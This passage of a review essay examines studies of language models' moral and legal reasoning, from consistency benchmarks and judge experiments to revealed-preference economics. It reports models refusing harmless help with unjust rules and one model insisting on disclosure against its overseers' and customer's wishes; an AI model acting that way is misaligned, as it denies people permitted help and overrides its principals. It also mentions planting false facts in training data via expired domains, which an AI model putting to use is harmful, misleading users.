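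The newer test also compares each model with itself, whereas Kilov and colleagues compared models with people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) explains the rationale for such tests: nobody can mark thousands of moral analyses as correct or incorrect, so the tester checks whether a model's answers stay stable under changes that should not matter. A model that overlooks a broken promise in both the original and the changed version of a case will therefore pass. The newer result shows that noise no longer destabilizes capable models' answers, but it does not show that they notice everything a careful person would, so it does not overturn the older result.

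### Grading the steps of an argument

Chiu and colleagues designed *MOREBENCH* to score moral reasoning without scoring the conclusion. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas come from people seeking advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Others put an AI system in charge of something, such as scarce medicine for sick children. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning would include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. Another language model then checks each answer against every criterion for that dilemma.

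Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its scores in maths, coding and science predicted how well it did. They also wrote 150 cases to test reasoning within five theories: Kant's ethics of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's ethics of character, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (which looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject) and David Gauthier's morality of rational bargaining. Models leaned towards some of these, notably Bentham's and Kant's. This poses a difficulty for a standard built on agreement and reciprocity, which has more in common with Scanlon's and Gauthier's theories.

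The best models satisfied roughly 60% to 75% of the weighted criteria. Zhu and Lazar disagree with the many readers who took this as a poor result. The philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. On 100 cases, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the human criteria by weight. Zhu and Lazar also argued that many human criteria were too specific, which broke the benchmark's own instructions. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for these criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and together they rewrote 44% of 11,450 criteria. Against the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models' original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

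The first result is the better one, but it proves less than the headline figure suggests. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the human criteria, although its essays scored only 54.4. If a model that small covers nearly as many criteria as the best model, listing considerations is easy and is weak evidence of skill in using them. Models also added many more points about balanced framing, uncertainty and practical steps, while philosophers added more about effects on careers and institutions and about general duties. The rewriting was bound to raise scores, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy.

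Zhu and Lazar also say that 60% means little without a human score for comparison. *MOREBENCH* provides a rough one, based on analyses of about 500 words that experts wrote for 30 of the cases. Two groups of high-quality analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, but its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so these averages could mean about 54 or about 77 out of 100. On either reading, the experts did not score far above the best models.

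A smaller benchmark, from *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether a model can reason from a stated principle. The researchers took arguments from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and asked 12 models to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. One argument starts from the claim that it is rational to refuse a machine that guarantees pleasure but cuts people off from reality, and concludes that pleasure is not the only thing of value in itself. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the model finds. A perfect score is 1, and the models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

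Kierans and colleagues suspected that the answer format had lowered the scores. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one, or split one claim into two correct halves and got no credit for either. The team reran five models with clearer instructions. Telling the models how they would be scored and how many premises to find raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. With the format that suited each model best, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. The team attributes a large share of the low scores to format, which seems overstated, since one fixed format recovered about a seventh of the missing marks and choosing the best format for each model afterwards recovered about a third. Faulty scoring may explain some of the remainder, because the automated judge agreed only moderately with a human judge.

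The most informative result was that scores barely fell when the source passage was removed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose considerably. The models had evidently already learned these famous arguments, which is a clear case of the facsimile problem. The benchmark tests whether a model can restate a published argument, and Kierans and colleagues accept that this doesn't show it can apply the theory to a new case.

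### Whether the verdict holds still

Libert and colleagues argue that a system following any moral standard would have four properties, and that testers can check for these from behaviour alone, without deciding which verdicts are right. In the formulas below, *p* is the share of runs in which a model takes a given action.

| Property | What it would require in the trimmer case | Score |
|---|---|---|
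| Verdict stability | Rewording the story without changing a fact leaves the verdict alone | S = 1 − √(average variance of *p* between paraphrases ÷ largest possible variance) |
| Monotonicity | As the neighbour's outlay rises from £10 to £400, the verdict on repayment may change but not change back | M = net change in *p* ÷ total movement in *p* |
| Decisiveness | Asking the same question 100 times gives mostly the same answer | D = 1 − 4 × average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
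| Pareto viability | If both neighbours want him to keep the trimmer and nothing forbids it, the model does not order its return | P = 2 × share of such cases correct − 1 |

S and M include corrections for random noise. The overall score C is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as zero, so complete failure on any one property makes C zero.

The study tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but is instructed to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one over cost. In the third, an agent at a financial company must choose between answering a question about data policy and only linking to the policy. Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, with further versions in which everyone's wishes and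 permissions supported the same action. In total, each model completed 10,500 runs.

| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Upgrade | Average C | Largest shift from paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
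| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The last column is alarming because rewording alone, with the stakes held fixed, took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never choosing an action to almost always choosing it. Any moral explanation the model gave for its choice would have left out the wording, which caused the change.

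The models did respond to some things that matter. Only five of the 27 pairings of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. The models failed more often on decisiveness. On data policy, six of the nine scored below 0.20, which is close to choosing at random. A random choice between two defensible options might be harmless for one customer, but a decision-maker that settles identical disputes in opposite ways treats somebody unfairly.

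High scores also need careful interpretation. Llama 3.3, the oldest and probably the weakest of the nine models, got a perfect score on the chemical spill, where Libert and colleagues say several of the smaller models scored highly by deferring to the engineer however high the stakes. A model that always follows one habit does well on three of the four properties without weighing anything. Only Pareto viability penalises this, and Claude Sonnet lost marks on it in the data policy case, where it insisted on disclosing the details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Libert and colleagues recognise the risk that training for high scores could produce rigid rule-following.

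They conclude that language-model agents are not currently the kind of thing that can be aligned, meaning fitted to human values. Three scripted scenarios cannot support that conclusion. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether a human support agent would reach 0.75. Developers have also since replaced several of these models. But the instability is hard to dismiss, because it exceeded 50 points in eight of the nine models.

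### The case for the models

Lazar thinks the critics have forgotten how much models have improved. Until about 2022, he writes, it was fanciful to think an AI system could show any moral competence, and now the best ones are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He invites sceptics to put their hardest dilemma to a top model with reasoning switched on. He also points out that models make mostly sensible decisions about which requests to answer and which to deflect, across enormous numbers of conversations. His view carries some weight because he co-wrote both the critical survey and the 2025 experiments, so he is partly disagreeing with his own earlier position.

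Some of his claims go beyond his evidence. He writes that models beat people, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. But in the 2025 study, philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where no model significantly beat the public on that task. He describes no human comparison in the larger test. His more limited core claim is that frontier models, when given a written case, can recognise the relevant reasons and argue sensibly from them. The *MOREBENCH* results support that claim reasonably well, even after discounting the rewritten criteria.

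Lazar's lab labelled 190 video clips to test moral reasoning about scenes rather than texts, but he draws no firm conclusion from them. The lab also tested for "blind refusal", where a model declines to help someone get round an unjust, illegitimate or absurd rule even though helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at almost the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. Grok helped almost indiscriminately, even with obviously harmful requests. Lazar attributes these results to the later rounds of training rather than a lack of ability and, in OpenAI's case, also to the company's written guidance for its models. If he is right, a model might analyse an unjust rule well in an essay and still refuse to help someone get round it, and a benchmark of written analyses would not detect that refusal.

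Lazar suggests making verdicts more coherent by asking a model many times and taking the result on which its answers converge. This would reduce the effect of random variation between answers, at least where a model leans slightly one way, but not the effect of wording. The rates that Libert and colleagues report for each paraphrase already come from 100 runs, and a majority vote over those runs would return a firm verdict for one phrasing and the opposite for another. Someone using a model to settle the trimmer dispute would have to vary the phrasing too, and should probably include the story as each neighbour tells it. Libert and colleagues cite research in which verdicts that survived small changes of wording still flipped when the same events were told from a different point of view.

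## How language models perform at legal judgement

When neighbours give different accounts of a dispute, courts hear both, then work out who has something at stake, who holds title and what the parties owe each other from their dealings. This comes close to the three-step standard. Judges also publish their reasons, and researchers can compare a model's verdicts with past rulings. But models have been trained on many of those rulings, so the facsimile problem is probably at least as bad in law as in ethics.

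If the hedge-trimmer dispute went to court, the judge would have up to four tasks. She would have to find the rule on borrowed goods and might have to interpret its words, for example by deciding whether a new blade is a "repair" or an "improvement". She would then apply the rule to what the neighbours did, but she might depart from it if following it would be unjust, as judges occasionally do. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and most experiments concentrate on one.

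### Finding the rule and reading its words

Lawyers have embarrassed themselves most publicly with language models by using them to find the applicable rule. Courts increasingly receive filings that cite cases a model invented, and some courts have imposed sanctions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner.

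Readers can catch such errors if they already know the law. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recounts how the English appeal judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, recognised the answer as what he was about to write, and put it in his ruling. A judge who knew less about that area would have needed the summary more but been less able to check it. Most of the experiments on applying law give the model the rule, so they don't test whether the model can find it.

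More judges and scholars have argued about using models to interpret legal texts. In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom heard an insurance case that raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". He consulted a model and found its answer helpful, although the question did not decide the case. Many American judges try to give a legal text its ordinary meaning, the one a typical speaker would take from it. Newsom thought models might help with this because they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary language. He was cautious, repeating both "consider" and "might" for emphasis in a passage of his opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog.

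Other supporters go further and hope that consulting a model will make judges more objective by replacing their own sense of a word with evidence. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. A judge still chooses which model to ask and how to word the question, and those choices can determine the answer.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. One of their two reasons is what they call the reliability gap. They re-examined examples that supporters had published and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could change the answer, often enough to alter who would win. They compare consulting a model in this way to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found the same weakness in its own tests, where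 changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

A careful judge could reduce this problem by asking many times in many ways, but that would not close what Grimmelmann and colleagues call the epistemic gap, which is whether the answers measure the right thing. Their example is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. However large and well run, the survey would measure only what those people believe. Similarly, a model's answer about "landscaping" reflects its training text and later rounds of training, whereas the court wants to know how ordinary readers of an insurance policy would understand the word. The model's answer may match their understanding, but someone has to check whether it does.

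*Not ready for the bench* compared models' answers with people's and found only a weak to moderate correlation. Arbel (2025), however, reports in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that models reproduced the results of human studies on negligence, consent and contract. Both findings could be right, because judging whether a driver was careless is a different task from judging whether a trampoline is landscaping. If so, researchers will have to establish a model's value as evidence separately for each kind of question. Grimmelman and colleagues use trademark surveys, which courts already accept as evidence of what shoppers think, to illustrate the work that supporters of consulting models still have to do.

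People can also tamper with a model's training data, a weakness that dictionaries mostly lack. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* reports a speaker's warning, based on work by researchers at Google, that someone could plant a false fact in that data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. A company that used the same disputed word in thousands of contracts might find it worth paying that much to influence how a model interprets the word.

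### Applying the rule to the facts

The best-known test of how language models apply law was first run on people. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision fitted a precedent and whether the papers made the defendant seem sympathetic. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

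In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They concluded that GPT-4o was "a formalist judge", meaning one who decides by the legal rules alone.

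By their account, GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. But Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, and an experienced judge may be right to give a weak precedent little weight. The model's strong response to it could just as well be a mistake about how much it counted. The results for the judges are also uncertain, because only about eight of the 32 judges saw each of the four versions of the case.

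*Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), a larger experiment, asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law governed a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved lived in the other state. Half the judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a flexible standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, and this time sympathy had no detectable effect.

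The law also had little effect. In the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that about 77% of judges followed the law under Wyoming's rule and under 50% did so under South Dakota's standard. In *Law Matters*, a summary for a legal blog, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges meant to apply the flexible standard tended to apply the older fixed rule instead.

Posner and his collaborators later gave this case to two newer models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, which is a little unfair to the judges, because a flexible standard is meant to leave them some discretion. But discretion probably explains little here. Sympathy did not sway the judges, and many drifted towards a rule they had been told not to use, which seems more like habit or confusion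 than good judgement. In a real court, clerks would probably have researched such a technical question for them first.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), another study, compared sentences given by models and judges against the average of the judges' sentences, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately than people. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because when judges disagree, some of their sentences must differ from their own average, so a program that always gave the average sentence for a case would beat them without weighing anything.

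### Departing from the rule

Legislators cannot foresee every case, and a rule that works well in general will sometimes give a result that seems wrong. Lawyers call the correction of such results equity. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided cases in which law and justice conflicted with how laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decided them. Their six experiments included about 50,000 decisions.

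The people in Katz and Zamir's study balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, as did asking what a judge would decide instead of asking for a decision, though they remained far more rigid than people. The effect of asking for a prediction suggests that models have learned something about when judges bend rules but do not use it when making their own decisions.

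If models do not find the balance unaided, perhaps a lawmaker could set it for them. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested this with 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. A utilitarian counts the lives saved, while a deontologist holds that some duties, such as not trading one person's life for another's, apply whatever the consequences. Legal systems differ over which approach to follow. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people in a building, while some common-law jurisdictions accept utilitarian reasoning in cases of necessity. A machine that advises judges should follow the approach of the country where it is used, whatever leaning it picked up in training.

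Engel and colleagues put each dilemma to three OpenAI models between 25 and 100 times. Without instructions, the models were substantially more utilitarian than people. The researchers then instructed them to decide as utilitarians, as deontologists, or by balancing the two approaches. GPT-3.5 was easy to steer but often refused to decide. GPT-4 remained utilitarian and mostly ignored the deontological instruction. The newest of the three, o3-mini, followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance the two approaches when asked.

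Trolley problems are very different from most legal work, and better models have since replaced all those tested in both studies. Still, the studies found similar behaviour across different cases and models. Several models went to whichever extreme the instructions named, and none reliably held a position in between. This matters for the trimmer case, where respect for her property and repayment for his blade both deserve some weight.

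### Is consistency a virtue?

Surden (2024), in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, traces the ideal of a judge without discretion back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The strongest form of legal formalism was the hope for laws so clear that a machine could apply them without bias or human judgement. This is appealing because an unlikeable defendant has the same right to a correct ruling as a likeable one, and the judges in the war crimes experiment apparently did not respect that right.

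Posner is not persuaded. He says law students are formalists too, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, describes the judges' susceptibility to legally irrelevant facts as either their "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", and says these may be the same thing.

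The judges' written reasons do not mention the defendant's character, which counts against calling their decisions wise. A judge who departs from a rule for the sake of justice can normally explain why. These judges either did not notice that the defendant's character had influenced them or did not think it was a reason they could defend.

Following a rule does not show that a decision-maker lacks judgement. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees, which ask a few questions in a fixed order, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If rule-like behaviour ruled out judgement, those judges would lack it too. In a routine case, the rule may cover everything relevant, so a verdict that follows it can still be a judgement. Exceptional cases are more revealing, because the decision-maker has to notice that the rule has left something out. Models did badly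 in Katz and Zamir's experiments, which come closest to testing this ability.

A model can give the same answer every time it is given the same text, yet change its answer when the question's format changes. Katz and Zamir found far less random variation among models than among people, but Grimmelman and colleagues found that models' answers changed with small details of the set-up. This sensitivity should trouble formalists, who wanted verdicts to depend only on the law and the facts.

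Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on published opinions, which contain the formal reasons judges give, what he calls the "official story" of law, and little about what actually moved them. On this view, a model may follow the reasoning judges claim to use more closely than judges do. He still prefers a person for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes an appeals court that is also cautious. Borrowing a senator's words, the court insists that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

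### Whether a machine can make law

Some lawyers object to machine-made law however good it is. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose work underlies much of the natural-law tradition, defined law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made and published by whoever has care of the community. The law professor Jeremy Christiansen imagined an AI legislature called Congress.ai and argued that its laws would be invalid because a machine cannot reason.

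Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, in *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, reply that pens cannot reason either, and nobody thinks this invalidates written laws. They see an AI system as another way for people to write down their reasoning. Their example is a program they built to predict US Supreme Court decisions from the written arguments. They chose what it would measure, including how authoritative and emotional the writing was, and regard each choice as a small act of legislation that anyone could read in the code and amend.

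The pen comparison works reasonably well for that program, because a pen adds nothing to what its user has decided and the three programmers selected their own measures. It works much less well for a language model. Nobody selected the model's numbers one by one, and its developers often cannot say what a particular number does. The developers used their reason to choose the data and methods, but it is a stretch to call a law the model produces their ordinance.

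Gandall and colleagues also claim that their program was 99% accurate over two Supreme Court terms. That figure deserves suspicion, because Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four leading language models on every case argued in a recent term and found that the usual measures overstated how well the models predicted rulings. Even perfect accuracy would not show that a program had reached its answers by reasoning.

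The reply has a larger problem with Aquinas's requirement that law be made by someone who has care of the community. Gandall and colleagues concede that the reasoning inside a commercial model would belong to its unelected developers. Developers do not have care of the community in Aquinas's sense, so a law could be reasonable and still fail his test. As a fallback, the three argue that people will have to obey machine-made law anyway. They attribute to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the view that law is whatever the state will kill people for disobeying, although Hart spent much of his best-known book arguing against a very similar view.

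Avery raises a similar question without relying on natural law. He distinguishes "easy" problems with legal AI, such as bias and secrecy, for which people can imagine solutions, from a "hard" one. A patient whose operation is performed perfectly by a robot has still had an operation, but it is less clear that a perfect statute written by a machine is law, because law's authority may depend on people having deliberated over it. The evidence that people care who decides is fairly strong. Engel and colleagues cite research in which people preferred a human judge even when they knew that the robot judge was more accurate. But this preference could fade as people get used to machines, and its existence does not show that it is justified.

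### Law as a standard for machines

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that machines obey law instead of making it. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write most of the principles their models follow, with little public scrutiny. Laws in a democracy at least come from institutions that citizens can hold to account. They would design AI systems to follow the laws a person would have to follow. A system selling a product, for example, would not make fraudulent claims about it, even if the law on fraud did not technically apply to machines.

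They also want to borrow the law's methods and structures. Judges have developed ways to apply general words to unforeseen cases, and a model could use these to interpret a developer's written constitution. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask the person they act for what that person wants. A system that handled someone's money could follow the same rule.

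The proposal doesn't settle whose law a system should follow when it runs on servers in one country and advises a user in another. Legal concepts such as intent may not fit machines. The evidence on interpretation is a further difficulty, because a law restrains a model only to the extent that the model interprets it consistently. Kolt and colleagues accept that current systems cannot do the more complex moral reasoning that some methods of interpretation require. They present legal compliance as a minimum, to which developers would have to add other standards.

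A requirement to obey the law can only be a lower bound, partly because the law gives people rights without requiring them to use them. *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments in which one party to a contract suffers genuine hardship. People in the other party's position sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. Both enforcement and mercy would have been lawful, so a requirement to obey the law could not have settled which the model should choose.

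The hedge trimmer case shows the same gap. In many legal systems, the woman could probably take it back with its new blade and pay nothing, because she never asked for the work. A model that had learned only to keep within the law could correctly give her that answer, but nothing it had learned would lead it to mention that her neighbour spent £40 on a blade she is going to use.

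## Demonstrated interests and what acts can show

The first step of the three-step standard relies on evidence like the neighbour's £40. Economists have tried since the 1930s to use people's choices to infer what they want, and they still disagree about how much a choice can show.

### Three versions of the idea

The American economist Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference, beginning in 1938, to explain what people buy without guessing at their feelings. An economist records a person's purchases and the prices at the time, then works out what else the person could have afforded. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another has revealed that she prefers the first. With enough purchases, the economist can rank the bundles, though usually incompletely.

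Murray Rothbard's version, demonstrated preference, infers a preference from a single act. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he argues that a man who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film preferred the concert, and that a man who spends five dollars on a shirt preferred it to anything else he could have done with the money. Rothbard objected that Samuelson had to assume that people's rankings stay the same over time. A person can rationally change their mind, though it may be irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time.

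Rothbard is right to avoid the assumption, but if rankings can change at any moment, the £40 shows only what the neighbour preferred in the shop, not what he wants now, when someone has to settle the dispute. The economist Alan Sweezy also objected that "each individual acts as he desires" is an empty statement if the act is the only evidence of the desire. Rothbard replied that human action, unlike the movement of a stone, has a purpose, so there must be some desire behind it and the act shows which. That establishes that a desire exists, but an onlooker may still describe the options differently from how the chooser saw them.

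The Natural Law Institute looks for investment to establish who has an interest in what, and would treat each interest as valid property unless it violates someone else's. Štěpán counts anything people defend, improve or maintain, including their possessions, time, attention, reputation, privacy and opportunities. He also counts giving up an opportunity as investment, so a man who passes up a profitable chance to rob his neighbours has invested in the rules of property. This stretches the idea too far, because everyone gives up countless opportunities every day. A usable test would have to count only efforts or losses that somebody can point to.

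| Version | Input | Output | What the blade shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference (Samuelson) | Purchases, prices and budgets | A ranking of bundles, assumed to last | He ranks the blade above whatever else he could have bought for £40 |
| Demonstrated preference (Rothbard) | One act | One comparison, true at that moment | He preferred the blade, when he bought it, to any other use of the £40 |
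| Demonstrated interest (Natural Law Institute) | Effort, money or risk spent on a thing | A link between a person and a thing, with no ranking | He has an interest in the trimmer |

At this step the standard needs a list of the people with something at stake, and only the institute's version produces one. Samuelson's version has the advantage that a person's choices can contradict it.

### What consistency proves

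The weak axiom of revealed preference is the simplest consistency test. If someone buys bundle *x* when she could afford a different bundle *y*, she must not buy *y* on another occasion when she could afford *x*. If prices are *p* when she buys *x* and *p′* when she buys *y*, the axiom requires that *p′·x* > *p′·y* whenever *p·x* ≥ *p·y*, where *p·x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*.

Suppose a man buys coffee and tea for the week. In the first week coffee costs £1 and tea £2, and in the second the prices are reversed.

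| | Cost of 1 coffee and 2 teas | Cost of 2 coffees and 1 tea | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: prices (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = £5 | 2 + 2 = £4 | 1 coffee and 2 teas |
| Week 2: prices (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = £4 | 4 + 1 = £5 | 2 coffees and 1 tea |

In each week he could have bought the other week's bundle and had £1 left over. He has therefore revealed that he prefers each bundle to the other, so he can't have been following a fixed ranking on which more is better.

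Economists also measure how serious a violation is. To calculate one measure, the critical cost efficiency index, they shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. Here the bundle he rejected always cost 80% of what he spent, so the index is 0.8, compared with 1 for perfectly consistent choices.

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so it can miss longer loops in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom, GARP, rules out loops of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a utility function, which gives each bundle a stable numerical score, could explain all of them.

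Afriat's theorem does not show that anyone consults such a score, or that the score measures the buyer's own good. A man who shops from his sister's lists could pass the test, but the score would reflect her ranking. A shopper can also pass without really being tested. If prices never change and she only gets richer, purchases that use up her budget each time cannot violate the axiom, because she could never have afforded the later bundles earlier. Failing the test also proves little, since the coffee drinker may have changed his mind, as Rothbard would point out, or had visitors in the second week.

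### Where acts mislead

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people often choose out of commitment, even when they expect to end up worse off. He imagined a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Anyone who ignored her manners would call her inconsistent, because her preference between an apple and nothing changes with the number of apples in the bowl.

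Rothbard's followers can reply that she did what she most wanted after taking everything, including manners, into account. That reply is fair if the aim is only to find out what moves people, but it gives up the inference that people benefit from what they choose, which Rothbard needed to rebuild the theory of welfare. His chapter on *Welfare Economics* allows only preferences that people have shown in action, not hypothetical ones. Megger (2024) argues that demonstrated preference is not enough to support Rothbard's conclusions about welfare, monopoly and public goods. In *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, Fegley and Israel answer a different attack on Rothbard by arguing that his critics misunderstand what his school means by welfare. But if "welfare" means only getting what one chose, the claim that free choices increase it is nearly true by definition. For settling quarrels, it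 is probably enough that the neighbour cares about the trimmer, whether or not caring about it does him any good.

People also make mistakes. If the neighbour had bought a blade that didn't fit, nobody would conclude that he wanted it not to fit. Addiction is a harder case, because an addict can spend more on a drug than on anything else. Štěpán classes selling addictive things as baiting people into what they would regret if they fully understood the consequences, so even he does not treat all spending as a reliable guide to what people want. The best reply is to look at more of what the person does. If a smoker buys cigarettes but also pays for a course to help her quit, she has shown two interests, and the course is a reason to doubt that the cigarettes reflect what she wants overall. This is safer than letting a decision-maker overrule her because it thinks smoking is foolish, but it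 doesn't help an addict who has never tried to stop.

Sen also worried that people adapt to deprivation. A tenant whose landlord has ignored ten complaints about damp may stop complaining, and after a few years may hardly notice the damp. Someone who looked only at her recent acts would conclude that she has no interest in a dry flat. Samuelson's theory does not support that conclusion, because it allows no inference about options a person could not have had. A careful decision-maker would therefore treat her silence as missing evidence and look at her earlier complaints, or at what tenants like her do when a dry flat becomes available. Neither kind of evidence would reveal much about someone who has never had the option of a dry flat and has sincerely stopped wanting one.

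Differences in wealth make spending a less reliable guide to how strong people's interests are. Suppose one woman has £500 and spends £50 to keep an allotment, while another has £50,000 and spends £500 to turn the same plot into a parking space. Counting pounds makes the richer woman's interest ten times as strong, but counting the share of what each woman has makes it a tenth as strong. The share seems closer to the truth, but it leaves out whether the poorer woman has a generous family or the richer one has five dependants. Štěpán calls time "an ultimate currency", and hours do allow a fairer comparison, except that the rich can pay other people to spend theirs. The simplest remedy is to treat spending as proof that an interest exists, but not as a measure of its strength. This works well unless two people want the same plot, in which case the decision needs some other basis.

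Even a deliberate, affordable act can have several motives. The neighbour may have bought the blade because he hoped to keep the trimmer, because he meant to return it in good order, or because he wanted a neat hedge before a party. The £40 could demonstrate an interest in the trimmer, in his reputation or in the hedge, and all three could appear on the institute's list. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences, explains that this is common because any two options can differ in thousands of ways, and the choice alone does not show which of them mattered. More choices help if different motives would have led to different choices. If he only wanted his own hedge cut, he would have had no reason to fit a new blade the day before returning the trimmer. One could also ask him, although people who prefer to judge interests by acts usually do so because they distrust answers.

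A strict rule that only demonstrated interests count fails most seriously for those who have not acted at all. Many animals do show interests by effort, as when a hen pushes through a heavy door to reach a nest. A newborn can cry, but she cannot give up anything to get the vaccination she needs, and people not yet born cannot act at all. Under this rule, a decision-maker could let a factory poison land that nobody will live on for another century.

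Others can invest on behalf of those who cannot, as parents do for children, but the money parents spend shows what the parents care about. A neglected child, who most needs protection, would have the fewest interests on record. It would be better to begin with what beings of a certain kind need, and let a guardian argue for it. A baby, for example, has an interest in clean air whether or not anyone has paid for it. This is sensible, but it again requires the judgements about what is good for people that the evidence of acts was supposed to replace.

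### How a machine could infer interests

A machine that infers interests from conduct has to solve what computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the machine starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it.

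Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every outcome were worth nothing to the neighbour, anything he did would be as good as anything else, so a reward of zero fits all possible conduct. The machine therefore needs an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. Assuming that people always choose the best option would make it read every mistake as a desire. Researchers more often assume that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always:

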